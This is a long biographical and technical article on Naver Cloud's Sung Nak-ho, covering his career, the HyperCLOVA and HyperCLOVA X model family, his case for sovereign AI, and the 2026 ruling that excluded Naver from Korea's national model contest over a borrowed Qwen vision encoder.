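# Sung Nak-ho: career, the HyperCLOVA X models, and public views on sovereign AI and safety

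## Career from game development to head of AI technology at Naver Cloud

Sung Nak-ho (성낙호) is a Korean software engineer who heads technology at Naver Cloud and leads the development of HyperCLOVA X, the company's family of large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write. Sung made video games before working on AI.

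Sung's name has no standard English spelling. It appears as Sung Nako in Naver's English press releases, Nako Sung in the research papers, and Sung Nakho on the English pages of one Korean newspaper. Nakho Sung is also used. On programmers' sites, Sung appears as nakosung or nako_sung.

Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine, along with businesses in e-commerce, cloud computing and user-generated content. In 2024 it became the first Korean internet company to pass 10 trillion won (about $7 billion) in revenue, according to *Choi Soo-yeon*, Fortune's short profile of Naver's chief executive. Its subsidiary Naver Cloud rents out computing power and sells AI to companies and public bodies. Naver's enterprise division, which centres on Naver Cloud, took in 153.7 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, up 21%, according to Han Jeong-ho's ZDNet Korea report *네이버 엔터프라이즈 부문, 2분기 매출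 21%↑…AI 인프라 성장 속도* (2026). In an interview with Han that November, *네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약…글로벌 공략 박차"* (2026), Naver Cloud director Kim Byeong-jun said the company wanted to become Asia's leading operator of "AI factories", large computing sites for training and running AI.

### Games and Unreal.js

Most public information about Sung's early years comes from Sung. Sung's GitHub profile, which survives in a third-party copy, has a list of "very old topics". It includes a chatbot and a bulletin board system from 1992, both on a "Sun host" (presumably a Sun Microsystems machine), a "dual-eyed self driving system" from 1995, and a game engine named styx and a distributed system named XIMP from 2000. Each entry is a single line, so it is unclear whether the 1992 chatbot was a student exercise or something people used. The profile also lists Sung's favourite programming languages over time,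 from Turbo Pascal through C++, Lua and JavaScript to Python, but no degree.

The profile names two of the "many game titles" Sung claims, AVA and Metro Conflict. Both are online first-person shooters that the Korean studio Redduck built on Unreal Engine 3, according to a Game Developer article about Redduck signing a Japanese publisher for Metro Conflict. AVA, short for Alliance of Valiant Arms, came out in 2007 and established the studio's reputation. This suggests that Sung worked at Redduck, but the profile names no employer for either game and the Game Developer article does not mention Sung.

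There is much better evidence for Sung's next employer, NCSOFT, the Korean company behind the Lineage games. NCSOFT published Unreal.js, which Sung calls the last game project before the move into AI. In the thread *Unreal.js* on the Unreal Engine forums, the user nako_sung answered questions about the software as its developer and mentioned that "we(ncsoft) are using this plugin" to build prototypes and extend the engine's editor. In a later post, nako_sung told a sceptical user that the NCSOFT development team was writing its whole prototype in JavaScript and hoped to keep Unreal.js in the finished game. Neither post gives a job title or a starting date.

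Unreal Engine is a toolkit for making 3D games. It draws the world and moves things in it, and developers program their game's rules on top. GameFromScratch's *NCSoft Add JavaScript Support to Unreal Engine* explained at the release of Unreal.js that developers could until then use Blueprints, an easy-to-learn system of diagrams, or C++, a fast language that works close to the machine. Unreal.js added JavaScript, the language of web pages.

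NCSOFT's *Unreal.js* plug-in runs V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, inside Unreal Engine. Unreal keeps a machine-readable catalogue of its own classes and functions, which the plug-in uses to make them all available to JavaScript. In the accompanying examples, one line of script places an object in the game world and another moves it. If a developer adds a new C++ function of the right kind, scripts can call it immediately, without connecting code. The plug-in also reloads script files when they change, so a developer can alter a game while it runs. Game makers could also use JavaScript's many free libraries. One early user generated a box with Three.js, a web graphics library, and passed its corners and faces to Unreal for display.

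The plug-in called JavaScript from Blueprints by way of text, which nako_sung admitted was slow, and users complained that the examples assumed too much knowledge. It went on sale in Epic's Marketplace on 1 September 2016, and NCSOFT's page lists support for engine versions as late as 5.1.

### The move to Naver and NSML

Sung probably joined Naver in 2017, though Sung's profile gives no joining date. A user posted a crash report to the forum with a log dated 13 December 2016, and nako_sung responded by rewriting the faulty clean-up code. Sung may have joined Naver earlier, since programmers often keep maintaining open-source code after they change jobs. By December 2017, Sung was the first author of a paper from Clova AI Research, a new Naver laboratory. Its founding head, Sung Kim, held that post from 2017 to 2020, according to the Milken Institute's biography *Sung Kim*. Kim, who later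 co-founded the AI company Upstage, is a different person and co-authored the 2017 paper with Sung Nak-ho.

Sung's interest in AI predates the job. The profile lists a project for GTC Korea in 2015 that used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The project was set in a miniature version of the battle game League of Legends with several AI players.

*NSML* (Sung, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for other researchers. Drawing on a year of discussion in an online group of more than 25,000 deep-learning researchers and developers, it reports that people were losing time to chores. Neural networks are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), which teams have to share. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network of the period, needed eight GPUs to train in a reasonable time. A cluster could have eight idle GPUs and still be unable to run the job because no single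 server had all eight free. Researchers were assigning machines by hand and copying datasets of many gigabytes between servers. They then logged in to each server to check on training, and often lost track of which settings had produced which result.

NSML (NAVER Smart Machine Learning) took over those chores. A researcher typed one command naming a program and a dataset, and the system packaged the code and requested hardware from a scheduler. The scheduler ran on one master machine, to which all the others regularly reported their free capacity. It assigned a server immediately if nobody was waiting and otherwise queued the job. NSML then built a container, an isolated software environment with its own library versions, attached the dataset and started training. Containers let two people who needed incompatible software work on the same machine. NSML saved copies of the model during training,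 so a researcher could pause, change a setting and continue, or repeat the experiment later. A leaderboard ranked the models trained on each dataset.

The evidence that the system helped is thin. Naver researchers tried a prototype with 80 GPUs on four tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and predicting film ratings. Sung and colleagues report "substantial efficiency improvements", but they support this with a summary of the testers' comments and give no timings against the old way of working. The testers found the system intuitive and liked its automatic graphs and records, but they also found that it sometimes froze for minutes, and wondered whether it was ready for the public. It could not yet handle reinforcement learning, the subject of Sung's 2015 project, because it required every task to have a fixed dataset.

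A year later, the prototype was closer to a company service. *NSML* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) lists Sung eleventh of twelve authors, which suggests that others were by then doing most of the work. The group had added a standby scheduler in case the main one failed, and a credit system to stop any one user from monopolising the cluster. The scheduler also handled the ResNet problem better, by putting small jobs on the servers with the fewest free GPUs and so keeping the emptier servers whole for large jobs. Teams could share code, data and models, and put a trained model into a commercial product straight from the platform. The group tested this version in three competitions that used real-world problems.

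The profile gives no dates for Sung's work from this point until 2023. It lists conversational agents for chat and telephone, recommendation engines for shopping and apps, work on AI speakers, financial AI, and HyperCLOVA, Naver's first large language model and the forerunner of HyperCLOVA X. Naver calls this kind of work hyperscale AI, a term common in Korea for very large models and the computing behind them. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, an account on a European Commission website, dates the start of Naver's heavy investment to autumn 2020 and the public unveiling of HyperCLOVA to 2021. There is no record of when Sung took charge of the technology. Sung's experience with NSML was certainly relevant, since training a very large model requires keeping many GPUs busy at once, but no source gives this as the reason Naver chose Sung.

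### Job titles and present position

In February 2023, NAVER announced HyperCLOVA X at its developer conference and introduced Sung, a keynote speaker, as "hyperscale AI technical lead" (NAVER, 2023). When the model went public that August, a photo caption accompanying Baek's (2023) Korea Times report, *Naver's HyperCLOVA X offers enhanced AI experience*, identified Sung as "head of Technology at Naver Cloud". Sung's own profile, whose newest entries date from mid-2025 or later, lists the title "Head of Hyperscale AI in NAVER, Clova AI". Asia Business Daily interviewed Sung in August 2025 as "Executive Vice President and Head of Hyperscale AI", while a NAVER press release on 29 December 2025 used the title "Executive Director of Hyperscale AI".

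Sung's most recent title is 기술총괄 (*gisul chonggwal*), Korean for "technology" and "overall charge". Kim Dong-won (2026) uses it in *성낙호 네이버클라우드 총괄 "국방 AI, 개별 적용 넘어 군 전체 '전력 지능화' 필요"*, a report on a seminar about military AI on 2 September 2026. "Technical lead", "head of technology" and "technology chief" are all fair translations, so different English titles need not reflect a change of job.

The Korean behind "executive vice president" and "executive director" is harder to trace. 기술총괄 describes what a person is responsible for, but Korean companies also give their managers a rank. For example, ZDNet Korea gives the rank of Kim Byeong-jun, the director with the AI-factory plans, as 이사 (*isa*). The two English titles seem to translate Sung's rank, but neither page includes the Korean, and translators use both phrases for more than one Korean grade. Asia Business Daily also discloses that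 it used AI translation. The change in title between August and December 2025 is therefore not enough to show that Sung was demoted. "Executive director" is the safer of the two titles because it comes from Naver, his employer.

"Technology chief" can also mislead because it sounds like chief technology officer. Kwak Yong-jae held that post at Naver Cloud in February 2023, and spoke at the same conference about data centres and chips while Sung spoke about the model. At least then, Sung was responsible for the company's AI, not all of its technology.

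As of 2 September 2026, Sung still held a senior technical post at Naver Cloud, as head of technology, more than seven months after the government dropped the company from its contest to choose national AI models. The chief executive was Kim Yu-won, according to *네이버클라우드 "보안에 연간 400억 투자...앞으로 더 늘릴 것"* (Bang Eun-ju, 2026), published two weeks later.

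## From HyperCLOVA to HyperCLOVA X: the models built under Sung

Naver unveiled HyperCLOVA in 2021, a year after OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 could perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, but it was a poor fit for Korea. Its training text was 92.7% English and less than 0.02% Korean, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which Naver's researchers described HyperCLOVA.

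The paper appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, and the conference record lists Sung last of 37 authors. In this field, the last author is usually a senior person who directed the work, which fits the job Sung later held.

### HyperCLOVA

The largest HyperCLOVA in the paper has 82 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Kim and colleagues kept GPT-3's basic design but changed the data. They gathered 561.8 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Almost half came from blogs, and much of the rest from online communities, news, readers' comments and Naver's question-and-answer site. The English and Japanese Wikipedias supplied less than 1%.

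The paper's results come from the 82-billion-parameter model and seven smaller ones, not from the 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA that Naver also announced. For the main tests, each model had trained on 150 billion tokens, just over a quarter of the collection. Training the 82-billion-parameter model on that many tokens took 13.4 days on 1,024 GPUs.

Korean also needed a different way of splitting text into tokens. GPT-3's method starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the pairs that most often occur together. An English letter takes one byte, but a Korean syllable such as 한 takes three, so the method can leave Korean in meaningless fragments. Korean also builds words by adding particles and endings to a stem. For example, 학교에서 ("at school") combines 학교 ("school") and 에서 ("at"). Naver's researchers first used a program to split each sentence into these parts, then applied the joining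 method only within each part.

To see whether this helped, Kim and colleagues compared three models of 1.3 billion parameters, each with a different way of splitting text into tokens. In one test, the models sorted news headlines into seven topics after seeing 70 labelled examples. The model with Naver's method scored 58.67 out of 100, and the one with GPT-3's method scored 48.32. The third model, which worked from whole characters, scored 23.94, partly because it had no token for some syllables, including one in the Korean word for "project". On other tests, the differences between Naver's method and GPT-3's were smaller. Exact answers in reading comprehension rose from 51.26 to 55.28 with Naver's method, scores for judging whether two sentences mean the same barely moved, and translation from Korean into English got slightly worse. The method was clearly worth having, though the researchers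 tested it on a model about a sixtieth the size of their largest.

The paper's phrase "state-of-the-art" overstates how well the 82-billion-parameter model performed. On all six measures in the main test, it scored below older, far smaller models trained for each specific task. On the headlines, it scored 72.66, against 82.64 for the specialised model.

HyperCLOVA's advantage was that it needed few examples. In one trial, a designer at Naver spent less than ten minutes preparing five examples of titles for shopping promotions, which the model used to write new ones. Nine experts preferred the model's title in 33% of comparisons and the human writer's in 31%, and rated the rest as ties. Naver built a tool called HyperCLOVA Studio so that staff who could not program could make prototypes this way.

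### HyperCLOVA X and the comparison with GPT-4

Sung presented HyperCLOVA X on 27 February 2023 at DEVIEW, Naver's developer conference, three months after the launch of ChatGPT. The talk included a demonstration, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils 'HyperCLOVA X'... "Creating a Massive AI Ecosystem"* (2023). Sung made a commercial argument for the model, saying that professional services need one that learns from data close to the user, such as a company's own records. Sung said HyperCLOVA X could adapt to a company with only a small amount of such data because it had already learned from 6,500 times more Korean data than ChatGPT, as quoted by NAVER.

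That number deserves caution. Naver did not give the size of either body of data, and its product page for HyperCLOVA X later used the same multiple for GPT-4, a different model. OpenAI has not published how much Korean text either model learned from. The figure may come from a comparison with GPT-3. Dividing 561.8 billion tokens by 6,500 gives about 86 million, roughly what a Korean share of just under 0.02% would come to in GPT-3's collection of about 500 billion tokens. This is a guess, but it would explain why the multiple stayed the same when Naver compared its data with a different model's.

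The launch slipped from July to August. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team, 2024) explained the changes but did not give the model's size. The training data was now one-third Korean, one-third other languages (mostly English) and one-third computer code. A new tokenizer, again built around Korean stems and endings, used an average of 676 tokens per Korean document, compared with 1,420 for GPT-4. Because a model processes text token by token, using fewer tokens means that Korean takes less computation and longer documents fit in the context window.

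The other big change was in how the model handled requests. HyperCLOVA continued whatever text it received, which is why it needed examples. For HyperCLOVA X, the team added supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers written by people, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this second stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The team ran this work on NSML, the system Sung had helped to build in 2017.

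Naver's best-known evidence for the result comes from KMMLU, a test of expert knowledge with 35,030 questions written in Korean rather than translated. About a fifth are about Korea, including its laws and geography. In February 2024, Naver announced that HyperCLOVA X had scored higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Gemini-Pro on average, and higher than GPT-4 on the Korea-specific questions. Sung called HyperCLOVA X a sovereign AI, meaning one that a country can build, run and control itself, and said its proven advantages in Korea would speed Naver's entry into foreign markets.

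HyperCLOVA X scored 55.21 on those questions, against GPT-4's 54.89. The gap of 0.32 points amounts to about 22 of some 7,000 questions. On a test of that length, chance in the selection of questions can move a score by more than a point, so the two models tied. That was still a respectable result for a Korean company in early 2024, but Naver claimed no lead over GPT-4 on the other four-fifths of the test, and Naver had taken part in developing KMMLU.

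Two other results on Naver's page are stronger evidence for HyperCLOVA X. It scored 84.14 on HAE-RAE Bench, a test of Korean language and culture, compared with 68.2 for GPT-4. On the common knowledge part of another test, KorNAT, it scored 70.7 and GPT-4 scored 38.6. All of these comparisons are now out of date, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times.

### Smaller models and SEED

Over the next two years, much of the work went into lowering costs. In April 2024 Naver released DASH, a light version priced at a fifth of the main model, and in August it released a version that could read images. In February 2025 it replaced the main model with one that had 40% fewer parameters and cost less than half as much to run. Naver reported that the new model beat the old one on all 19 benchmarks it tried and scored 79.6% on MMLU, the English test that inspired KMMLU. The new model could also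 follow video. Sung said cost was a priority because Naver has tens of millions of daily users, and at that scale a feature is practical only if each answer is cheap.

At an event on 23 April 2025, Sung said that Naver used HyperCLOVA X in about 300 projects a year and that around 40% of them ran on models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO*. His rule was to prefer the small model wherever it did the job well enough.

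Naver gave away three models of this kind at the event, under the name HyperCLOVA X SEED. The largest had 3 billion parameters and handled images and text, while the others, with 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion, handled only text. Developers could download the models, modify them and use them in products. Naver called them open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate because the licence barred competitors above a certain size, which open-source licences do not normally do.

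At the same event, a reporter asked why Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, had left HyperCLOVA X out of its list of major Korean models. Sung said Naver had complained to Stanford, but admitted that the company had concentrated on the technology and neglected its technical reports. Sung promised a new report for May.

### HyperCLOVA X THINK

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (June 2025), also by the HyperCLOVA X Team, describes Naver's first reasoning model, which can write out its working before it answers. The team wanted high-quality Korean text, which is much scarcer than English text, so it filtered strictly, keeping about one document in 70 in a sample of the raw data. It then used Naver's own models to write more Korean text on subjects such as law, education and history.

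The team first trained the model on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly Korean and English. It then used another 1 trillion tokens with less ordinary web text and more specialist material, including Korean medical literature and national economic reports. Up to this point the model could take in 8,000 tokens at a time. The team raised the limit to 32,000, then 64,000, then 128,000, enough for a long book. It also added long examples of worked reasoning written by Naver's models, keeping only those that passed its checks.

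The model then underwent supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, coding and science problems, along with general requests. Each reasoning example contained a question, a rough line of thought and a short final answer.

The team then trained the model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model generated several answers to each problem, and each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If, for example, three out of eight answers were correct, training made those three more likely and the other five less likely. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, there was nothing to compare, so the team dropped such problems from the batch during training. The team also gave smaller rewards for following the right format and for reasoning in the language of the question.

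Reasoning models often think for too long, which costs money, so the team put an instruction such as "Think for maximum N tokens" in the prompt, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384, and penalised the model for missing them. The final stage was training on human feedback, as with the 2023 model. Training on feedback alone made reasoning slightly worse, so the team mixed the checkable problems back into the same batches.

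Naver compared the result with three Chinese models from Alibaba's Qwen team and one from its Korean rival LG. These are some of the scores:

| Test | THINK | Qwen3 32B | QwQ 32B | LG's EXAONE Deep 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU (expert knowledge) | 69.7 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| CSAT (college entrance exam) | 83.2 | 81.9 | 84.7 | 69.7 |
| KoBALT (Korean linguistics) | 48.9 | 41.4 | 32.4 | 33.0 |
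| HAERAE (Korean culture) | 87.8 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

THINK led on every test here except the entrance exam, and its lead of more than 11 points on Korean culture is too large to be luck. Some of its other leads deserve less weight, because the team describes the rivals as similar in size but leaves THINK's own size blank. In the tests Naver ran itself, it also cut off every model's reasoning at 4,096 tokens, which probably hurt models that tend to reason at length. THINK's strength was knowledge of Korea more than general ability. When the team asked the same questions in English and Korean, THINK answered 74.5% correctly in both languages, while Qwen3 32B answered 81.0% correctly.

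### The omnimodal models

Sung next argued that text, however good, would not be enough. On 30 December 2025, Sung spoke at the first public presentation of the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, the science ministry's contest to choose and support national AI models. Sung compared a language model to "a brain that has only read books", which knows a great deal but has never seen, heard or touched anything. The quotation comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond "Book-Smart LLMs"... Naver Cloud Targets On-Site AX with "Omnimodal"*, an English version of a Korean report.

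Sung gave the example of a chart in a factory or office. A text model needs separate software to turn the chart into words, which costs money and loses part of the meaning. An omnimodal model, which processes text, images, audio and video together, can process the whole chart, including how its parts relate. Sung also said, repeating a point Naver had published the day before, that making a model bigger does little for subjects its data does not cover. Naver should therefore first collect material that is not on the internet, he said, such as undigitised records of daily life and spatial data on particular regions.

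Naver released two models to go with the argument. The smaller, 8B Omni, has 8 billion parameters and can take in and produce text, images and sound. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a system that turns a picture into a series of codes from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer does with text, and turns speech into 25 codes a second. The model only predicts the next item in the sequence, whether that is part of a word, a picture or a sound. Other components turn the predicted codes back into pixels and sound waves. Because the codes lose fine detail, encoders also give the model a fuller description of the image or recording.

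The team gives two reasons for building a model this way. People are not writing new text fast enough to train ever larger models, and a text model often loses some of its knowledge when developers add image and audio abilities afterwards. Naver exaggerated when it announced a model that learns from every kind of data together "from the outset". The team first trained 8B Omni on text alone, then taught it the image and audio codes with the text part frozen, and only then trained the whole model on 2.3 trillion tokens of mixed data.

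The second model, 32B Think, is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, separate from June's THINK model. (The English version of the Asia Business Daily report calls it "32B Sync", apparently a mistranslation.) Naver tested it on that year's College Scholastic Ability Test, Korea's university entrance exam. It reached Grade 1, the top band, in Korean, mathematics, English and Korean history, with full marks in the last two. It read the questions as images, whereas many models need the questions converted to text first.

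The exam was only weeks old, so its answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. But Naver ran the test itself, and its announcement does not report marks for Korean or mathematics. The result also offers little support for the omnimodal argument, because the model earned top grades with something close to the add-on approach that the 8B Omni team warned about. According to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the team first trained the model on text and taught it to handle images during fine-tuning, using a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL that soon became a matter of dispute.

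Sung was right that a model that can process charts has an advantage over one that can't. Whether it helps to build a single model that learns from text, images and sound is a separate question. Naver's announcement didn't include the comparison needed to answer it, between two models of equal size, one built that way and one not.

### The family in late 2026

Naver's releases in 2026 were more specialised. In June it presented HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, an omnimodal model with 4 billion parameters, at a conference on military science and technology, as Kang Seong-jeon (2026) reported in *네이버클라우드, 경량 옴니모달 모델 공개…"국방 환경 최적화"*. Naver designed it for drones and tactical vehicles, which have little computing power and may lose their connection to a data centre. Choi Hyo-kyung's September report for iNews24 lists its intended uses, including spotting objects in drone and coastal surveillance video,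 finding changes between satellite photographs and recognising military equipment.

The same month, Naver put a search model based on HyperCLOVA X into AI Tab, its AI search service, adjusting the model's size and structure for speed. AI Tab has since passed 10 million users, according to Lee Na-yeon's ZDNet Korea report of 30 October. In September, the government chose Naver Cloud to lead development of a cybersecurity model. Kim Dong-won reported that the model would have roughly 700 billion parameters and build on HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE, with separate versions for attack and defence.

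Naver is still developing a large general model. Hyun Dae-in (2026) reported in *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* that the company was building a HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters to compete with Chinese models in the second half of the year. Its selling point was to be efficiency, or how much it achieves per token. At the end of October, a Naver official told Lee only that the company was still improving HyperCLOVA X and increasing its parameter count.

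No outside tester appears to have ranked Naver's 2026 models against the current leaders, so it is hard to tell how far the family is from the world's best models. The closest thing to an independent ranking dates from December 2025, when Naver cited an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and described 32B Think as comparable to leading global models. In its own paper, the team makes the much weaker claim that 32B Think competes with models of similar size.

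## Sung's case for sovereign AI and the dispute over HyperCLOVA X's independence

Sung argues that Korea can build sovereign AI for its own needs and then sell other countries the means to do the same. He made this case most fully in his interview with Asia Business Daily on 11 August 2025. He said that nobody once imagined Korea exporting nuclear power plants or weapons, and that AI could become an export too. Naver planned to "build and export AI ecosystems tailored to each country".

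Sung called the rivalry between the United States and China a "golden time" for selling AI to countries that do not want to depend on the US or on big companies for their technology. Such a country may want AI that it controls and that works well in its own language, but lack the experience to build it. Naver already runs its own data centres, models and consumer services, a combination Sung called "full-stack AI". A supplier from a middle-sized country may also look less threatening than one from a superpower, though Sung did not make that point.

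Later events have strengthened the argument. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and two OpenAI models were also delayed, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). Other governments that relied on those models had no say in this.

A country that buys its AI from Naver may swap one foreign supplier for another, unless it also gets the model's weights and learns to train the next version itself. Sung gave no terms of sale. Training a good model may also be cheaper than the export plan assumes. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people, spent only about $15 million on computing to develop a model that outscored the best open American models. If that is right, some of Naver's potential customers could afford to train their own.

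Sung named Thailand and Saudi Arabia as governments already working with Naver, but did not say what either had bought. The best later evidence is a June 2026 joint announcement by Naver and the chipmaker Nvidia, which said that Naver was serving demand for sovereign AI "across Europe and the Middle East" (NVIDIA, 2026). It named no customers there and did not mention Thailand, so it does not show whether either partnership led to a national model.

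The other half of Sung's plan was a marketplace for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Sung wanted other companies to build agents for fields such as medicine, law and education, rather than have Naver build them all. Naver would connect those companies with customers, as its Smart Store service does for small online shops. This is a sensible role for a company with tens of millions of users, and it does not require the world's best model. According to the June announcement, Naver planned to launch an agent platform in Korea in the second half of 2026, using Nvidia's designs.

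### The Independent AI Foundation Model Project

Sung gave the interview just as Naver was entering the government's contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model Project. The science ministry had announced it in June 2025, and fifteen groups of companies and universities applied. In August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to review them about every six months and eliminate teams until two remained.

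The state offered computing power, data and money for researchers, but Naver took only the data and paid for most of its own entry. It did not need the government's GPUs because it was supplying them. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from Naver and SK Telecom for the other three teams, according to Kan and colleagues. Naver also went without help with labour costs and worked with young researchers from its partner universities, including Seoul National University and KAIST.

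The first review gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user tests. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the benchmarks included common international tests, a set from a government agency and targets specific to each team. Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Another 49 people with experience of AI, including start-up founders, tried websites built on the models and judged their usefulness and cost.

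A team also had to show that its model was independent, regardless of its score. The call for proposals specified a Korean model that the team had designed and pre-trained itself, with no licensing problems involving other companies' models. This ruled out a foreign model that a Korean team had only fine-tuned, or trained a little further for its own purposes. The call was less clear about a Korean team's own language model with a foreign component attached.

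### The Qwen encoder

Naver released HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think on 29 December 2025. By 6 January, outsiders had compared the weights of its vision encoder, which turns images into a form the main model can process, with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. They reported that the two were nearly identical. The circulating figure was a cosine similarity of 99.51%, although The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* described the similarity only as high.

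Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way. It is the sum of the lists' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3). It is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles.

A high cosine similarity can mislead when all the numbers are close together. The lists (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) score 0.995, even though one rises where the other falls. The critics therefore had good reason to also report the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first and gives −1 for the same pair. Care was needed because Upstage had just cleared itself of a similar accusation after a public check found errors in the statistics, and its accuser had apologised.

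Naver's case differed because the company admitted using the encoder. It called this a "high-level engineering decision" to use a proven, standard part, and said it had its own vision technology, VUClip. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which carries signals to the brain but does not do the thinking. The next day, a Naver representative told The Asia Business Daily that the company could switch to its own encoder later.

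Reports disagree about what Naver borrowed. Several name "Qwen 2.4", apparently by mistake, because Naver's paper *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* gives Qwen2.5, as does *hyperclovax vision v2*, the documentation for vLLM, software that runs the model.

The confusion over audio is more important. At the ministry's briefing on the results, officials said Naver had used borrowed video and audio encoders with their weights "frozen", or unchanged, according to a translated transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). That does not match the published description of 32B Think. The paper lists no audio encoder, and NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026) describes a separate module that turns speech into text before the model receives it. The paper also says the vision encoder kept learning throughout training, which fits the reported 99.51%, since an untouched copy would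 score 100%.

The ministry's description fits Naver's smaller model better. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* uses a ready-made audio encoder, apparently from Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, and a ready-made component that turns pictures into codes. Naver kept both frozen. DigitalToday identifies 32B Think as Naver's entry, but the experts may have reviewed both models, or officials may have confused the two when answering questions. Either way, Naver had started from another company's trained weights, which was the ministry's main objection.

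### The ruling of 15 January 2026

Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung announced the results on 15 January. LG came first with 90.2 points, and the five teams averaged 79.7. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped both NC AI, which fell short on performance, and Naver, which passed the benchmarks but failed on independence.

Ryu said a team could use open-source technology, but had to clear the weights and train them again on its own data. The ministry objected that Naver had relied on someone else's training, though it found no licensing problem with the encoders Naver used. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part played a minor role, but Ryu said this explanation came too late to count, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). As far as Ryu knew, Naver had not asked beforehand whether it could use the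 encoders.

Naver said it respected the decision and was not considering another attempt. The ministry had opened the vacant place to all applicants, including the teams it had just eliminated, and promised that first-round results would not count against them, so Naver could have used its own encoder and applied again. Kan and colleagues omit this when they write that the government "refused to reinstate" the company.

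Sung does not appear to have commented publicly on the ruling. Naver and its unnamed representatives gave the explanations in January, so the optic-nerve argument may not reflect Sung's own view.

### Was the ruling right?

Much of the dispute was about whether an encoder is part of a model's core. Naver's critics replied to the optic-nerve comparison that a vision encoder also picks out which parts of an image matter, which is closer to thinking than to carrying signals. They also pointed to its size, which unnamed industry sources told The Asia Business Daily was about 12% of the model's parameters. That figure looks far too high. *HyperCLOVAX SEED Text Think 32B hf*, a third-party version of the model with the vision parts removed, lists about 600 million parameters for the encoder and 33 billion for the language model, which puts the encoder's share below 2%.

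The encoder was small, as Naver said, but 32B Think needed it to read the college entrance exam from images, one of Naver's main demonstrations. Sung had also made processing more than text central to Naver's pitch, which made it awkward to use a foreign component for that purpose.

The claim that Naver could replace the encoder has held up fairly well. In June 2026, NAVER Cloud's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) described a vision encoder with 637 million parameters that the company had trained from random weights, and an audio encoder of its own. Naver used both in HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, which beat the older 8B Omni on every test Naver reported. Some of that gain must come from the new model's extra training in reasoning, so the scores do not show how good the encoders are by themselves. The scores also do not show that the encoders were ready in January. Replacing an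 encoder also requires training the main model to use the new encoder's output.

The worry about licences was weaker, because the usual open-source licences do not let a developer take back rights to copies it has already released. The project was meant to protect Korea if a foreign company raised its prices or withdrew permission to use its models, and critics asked what would happen if Alibaba did this with Qwen. Naver could probably have kept using the encoder it had. The greater danger is that Alibaba might stop releasing new ones, and a company that had never trained an encoder would then fall behind.

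This is why two professors quoted by DigitalToday could reach opposite conclusions. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argued that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently, and that a team with this right need not build everything from scratch. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University said a national model must carry no risk of technological dependence, especially if it will run important infrastructure. Lee Kyung-jeon's test is better for judging a finished model, but Lee Seong-yeop's is better for a programme meant to enable Korean teams to keep making models.

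Naver also suggested that rebuilding such parts was unnecessary. A representative said encoders "do not require retraining" and spoke of standing on the "shoulders of giants". This argument has some merit, since money spent copying a good free component can't be spent on anything new. But it conflicts with Naver's other defence, that the encoder was a minor part it could easily replace. If so, training one would have cost little compared with the rest of the model. The ministry replied that teams should not "free-ride" on other people's training experience, and gaining that experience was much of the point of the contest.

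Naver's strongest complaint was about the rules. Eight days before the ruling, a ministry official said there were no specific criteria for "from scratch" and no global standard. Ryu later said the guidelines and information sessions had made the meaning clear, but also promised more detailed rules for the next round, with scores based on how much of the training a team had done itself. Kan and colleagues say the government settled the rule on auxiliary parts only after the teams had submitted their models.

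Naver's own paper shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an independent model. The team chose which Korean web pages to train on using a filter it had built by fine-tuning another small Qwen model. Nobody seems to have objected, presumably because the filter is not part of the finished model, but it influenced what that model learned.

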